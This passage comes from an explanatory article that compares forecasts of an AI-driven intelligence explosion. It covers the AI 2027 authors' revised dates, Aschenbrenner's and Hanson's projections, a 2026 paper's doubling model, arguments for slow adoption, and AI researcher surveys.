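The alternative ending comes closest to giving an overall figure, with a fictional AI that expects it could advance civilisation by decades in a year or two.

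### How the authors' dates have moved

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later, according to a note they added in November 2025. Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, gave early 2028 as the date for superintelligence in *Introducing AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports that its representative dates were May 2031 for AI that writes software almost by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. These dates are 38 months apart, compared with nine months between similar milestones in the group's earlier story, so the group seems to have expected a slower takeoff as well as a later one.

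Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, superintelligence would arrive 49 months after the scenario's publication instead of 32, around May 2029.

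By late 2026 they had changed their minds again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the group titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the direction of the change but thought it went too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

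Within about a year, the group's forecast moved several years later and then earlier again. These revisions all concern when superintelligence will arrive. The group's estimate that mass-produced robots would follow a year later remains untested.

### Aschenbrenner's decade

Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He extrapolated from past trends. Bigger computers and better algorithms had each roughly tripled effective computing power every year, and developers were also finding ways to make models more useful.

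He estimated that companies could then run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. These would make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, making AI about 100,000 times as efficient. Superintelligence would follow by the end of the 2020s, and billions of superintelligences could do the next century's research in a matter of years.

His economic forecast was much vaguer. He wrote that growth might reach 30% a year, which would double the economy every 2.6 years, or perhaps several doublings a year. He also accepted that regulation and other social friction could delay all this.

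He worked out the AI stage in detail, including the shortage of computing power for experiments, but only sketched the later stages, in which AI directs factory workers and then robots replace them. His figure of a century of research in less than a decade is therefore more an illustration than a calculation.

### The September 2026 paper

Chan's co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

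One timetable starts with an estimate of how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

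They then calculate how fast AI would improve once it did all AI research:

1. Better software now doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months.
2. Each doubling also doubles the effective number of AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, but on average estimates this slows progress less than the extra researchers speed it up, so each doubling takes only 76% as long as the last.
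3. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI progresses more than ten times as fast. A year's progress at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

If the same pattern continued, AI would become infinitely good after 19 months. The authors acknowledge that such models break down at the extreme, but their tenfold speed-up comes only two months before the formula stops making sense. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, while training a large model can take three months or more. Companies would have to improve existing models instead of training new ones, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

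The estimates of how hard ideas are to find come from three areas of AI research. In two of them, the margin of error includes values at which progress would slow down rather than speed up. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

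Chan and colleagues are more cautious about other technologies. They write that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures, large-scale atom-by-atom manufacturing and other benefits forward by "years or decades". They also allow that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

### Hanson's eras of growth

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides economic history into eras of roughly steady growth and measures how much faster each era grew than the one before. Hanson's forecast does not depend on any particular AI system.

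| Era | Doubling time of the world economy | Times as fast as the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 |

In his 2008 article, Hanson used rounder figures of a quarter of a million years, 900 years and 15 years. These give a doubling time of three weeks to three months, somewhat longer than the week to a month he stated. He added that if the change resembled the Industrial Revolution, the economy would double annually within about three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

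A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, but energy use on Earth could double only about eight times before solar panels covered all the land. The rest of the growth would have to come from space or from using energy far more efficiently.

The bigger weakness is that Hanson had only two speed-ups to learn from, and economists have to guess the size of prehistoric economies, largely from population estimates. The pattern also doesn't explain why a third speed-up should happen. It is mainly useful as evidence that growth can change dramatically, as it has at least twice.

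### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and industries eventually reorganise around them. AI could greatly speed up the invention of new methods while the later stages continued at their old pace.

Electricity is their main historical example. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories gained little until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one central shaft, and simply replacing the steam engine with an electric motor didn't help much. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the building and retrained the staff.

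Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers tested it and found that it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test such tools carefully before relying on them.

Testing also slows product development. A company can learn how its driverless cars handle rare emergencies only by putting cars on the road, but it can't safely deploy many until it knows this.

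Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can try AI without relying on it much. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. These figures predate today's AI agents, so they are weak evidence about the present. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, more recently made the similar point that "enormous inertia" in the real world will delay a complete transformation of society, according to HotNews.ro.

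#### Replies from those who expect speed

Aschenbrenner thought that weak AI spreads slowly because companies have to redesign their work around it. An AI that could join a company like a remote employee would need much less preparation. So adoption might lag for years and then catch up suddenly.

In *AI 2027*, companies build new organisations instead of adapting old ones. A new factory has no central shaft to remove and no staff to retrain. The United States and China both waive their rules because of the arms race between them. Alexander also replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that many people start using AI at work without waiting for their employers to reorganise.

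These replies deal well with the example of electricity but less well with medicine. A government can waive a building permit in a day, but it can't make a drug's long-term side effects appear any sooner. The slow view is weakest for chips and data centres, because the companies that develop AI also buy the equipment and can adopt a better design as soon as someone can make it.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team published a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" therefore applies mostly to a world without superintelligence, but their examples still suggest which delays a superintelligence would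 have to overcome.

### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) reported the results of its autumn 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey had 2,778 participants, about 15% of the researchers contacted.

Some respondents read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

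| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Slightly more than half of the respondents gave the argument at least roughly even odds, but fewer than a third thought it likely.

The 2022 survey, which 738 people answered, asked more directly what would happen after human-level AI, defined as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimated the chance that global technological progress would then increase dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, the same as in the 2016 survey.

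"Every task" includes physical work, so the two-year period begins only after robots can replace plumbers and factory workers. But in *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes before most of the robots are built. The researchers were therefore more sceptical of a rapid transformation than they appear from the 20% figure.

There are several reasons not to put much weight on these numbers. Most people who received the survey didn't answer it. The people who answered know about AI, but not necessarily about drug trials or factory construction. The questions also didn't specify how to measure the rate of technological progress, so respondents may have had very different measures in mind.

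The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Since the wording changed their forecast by 69 years, respondents probably can't predict very precisely what will happen in the two years after machines reach that point.
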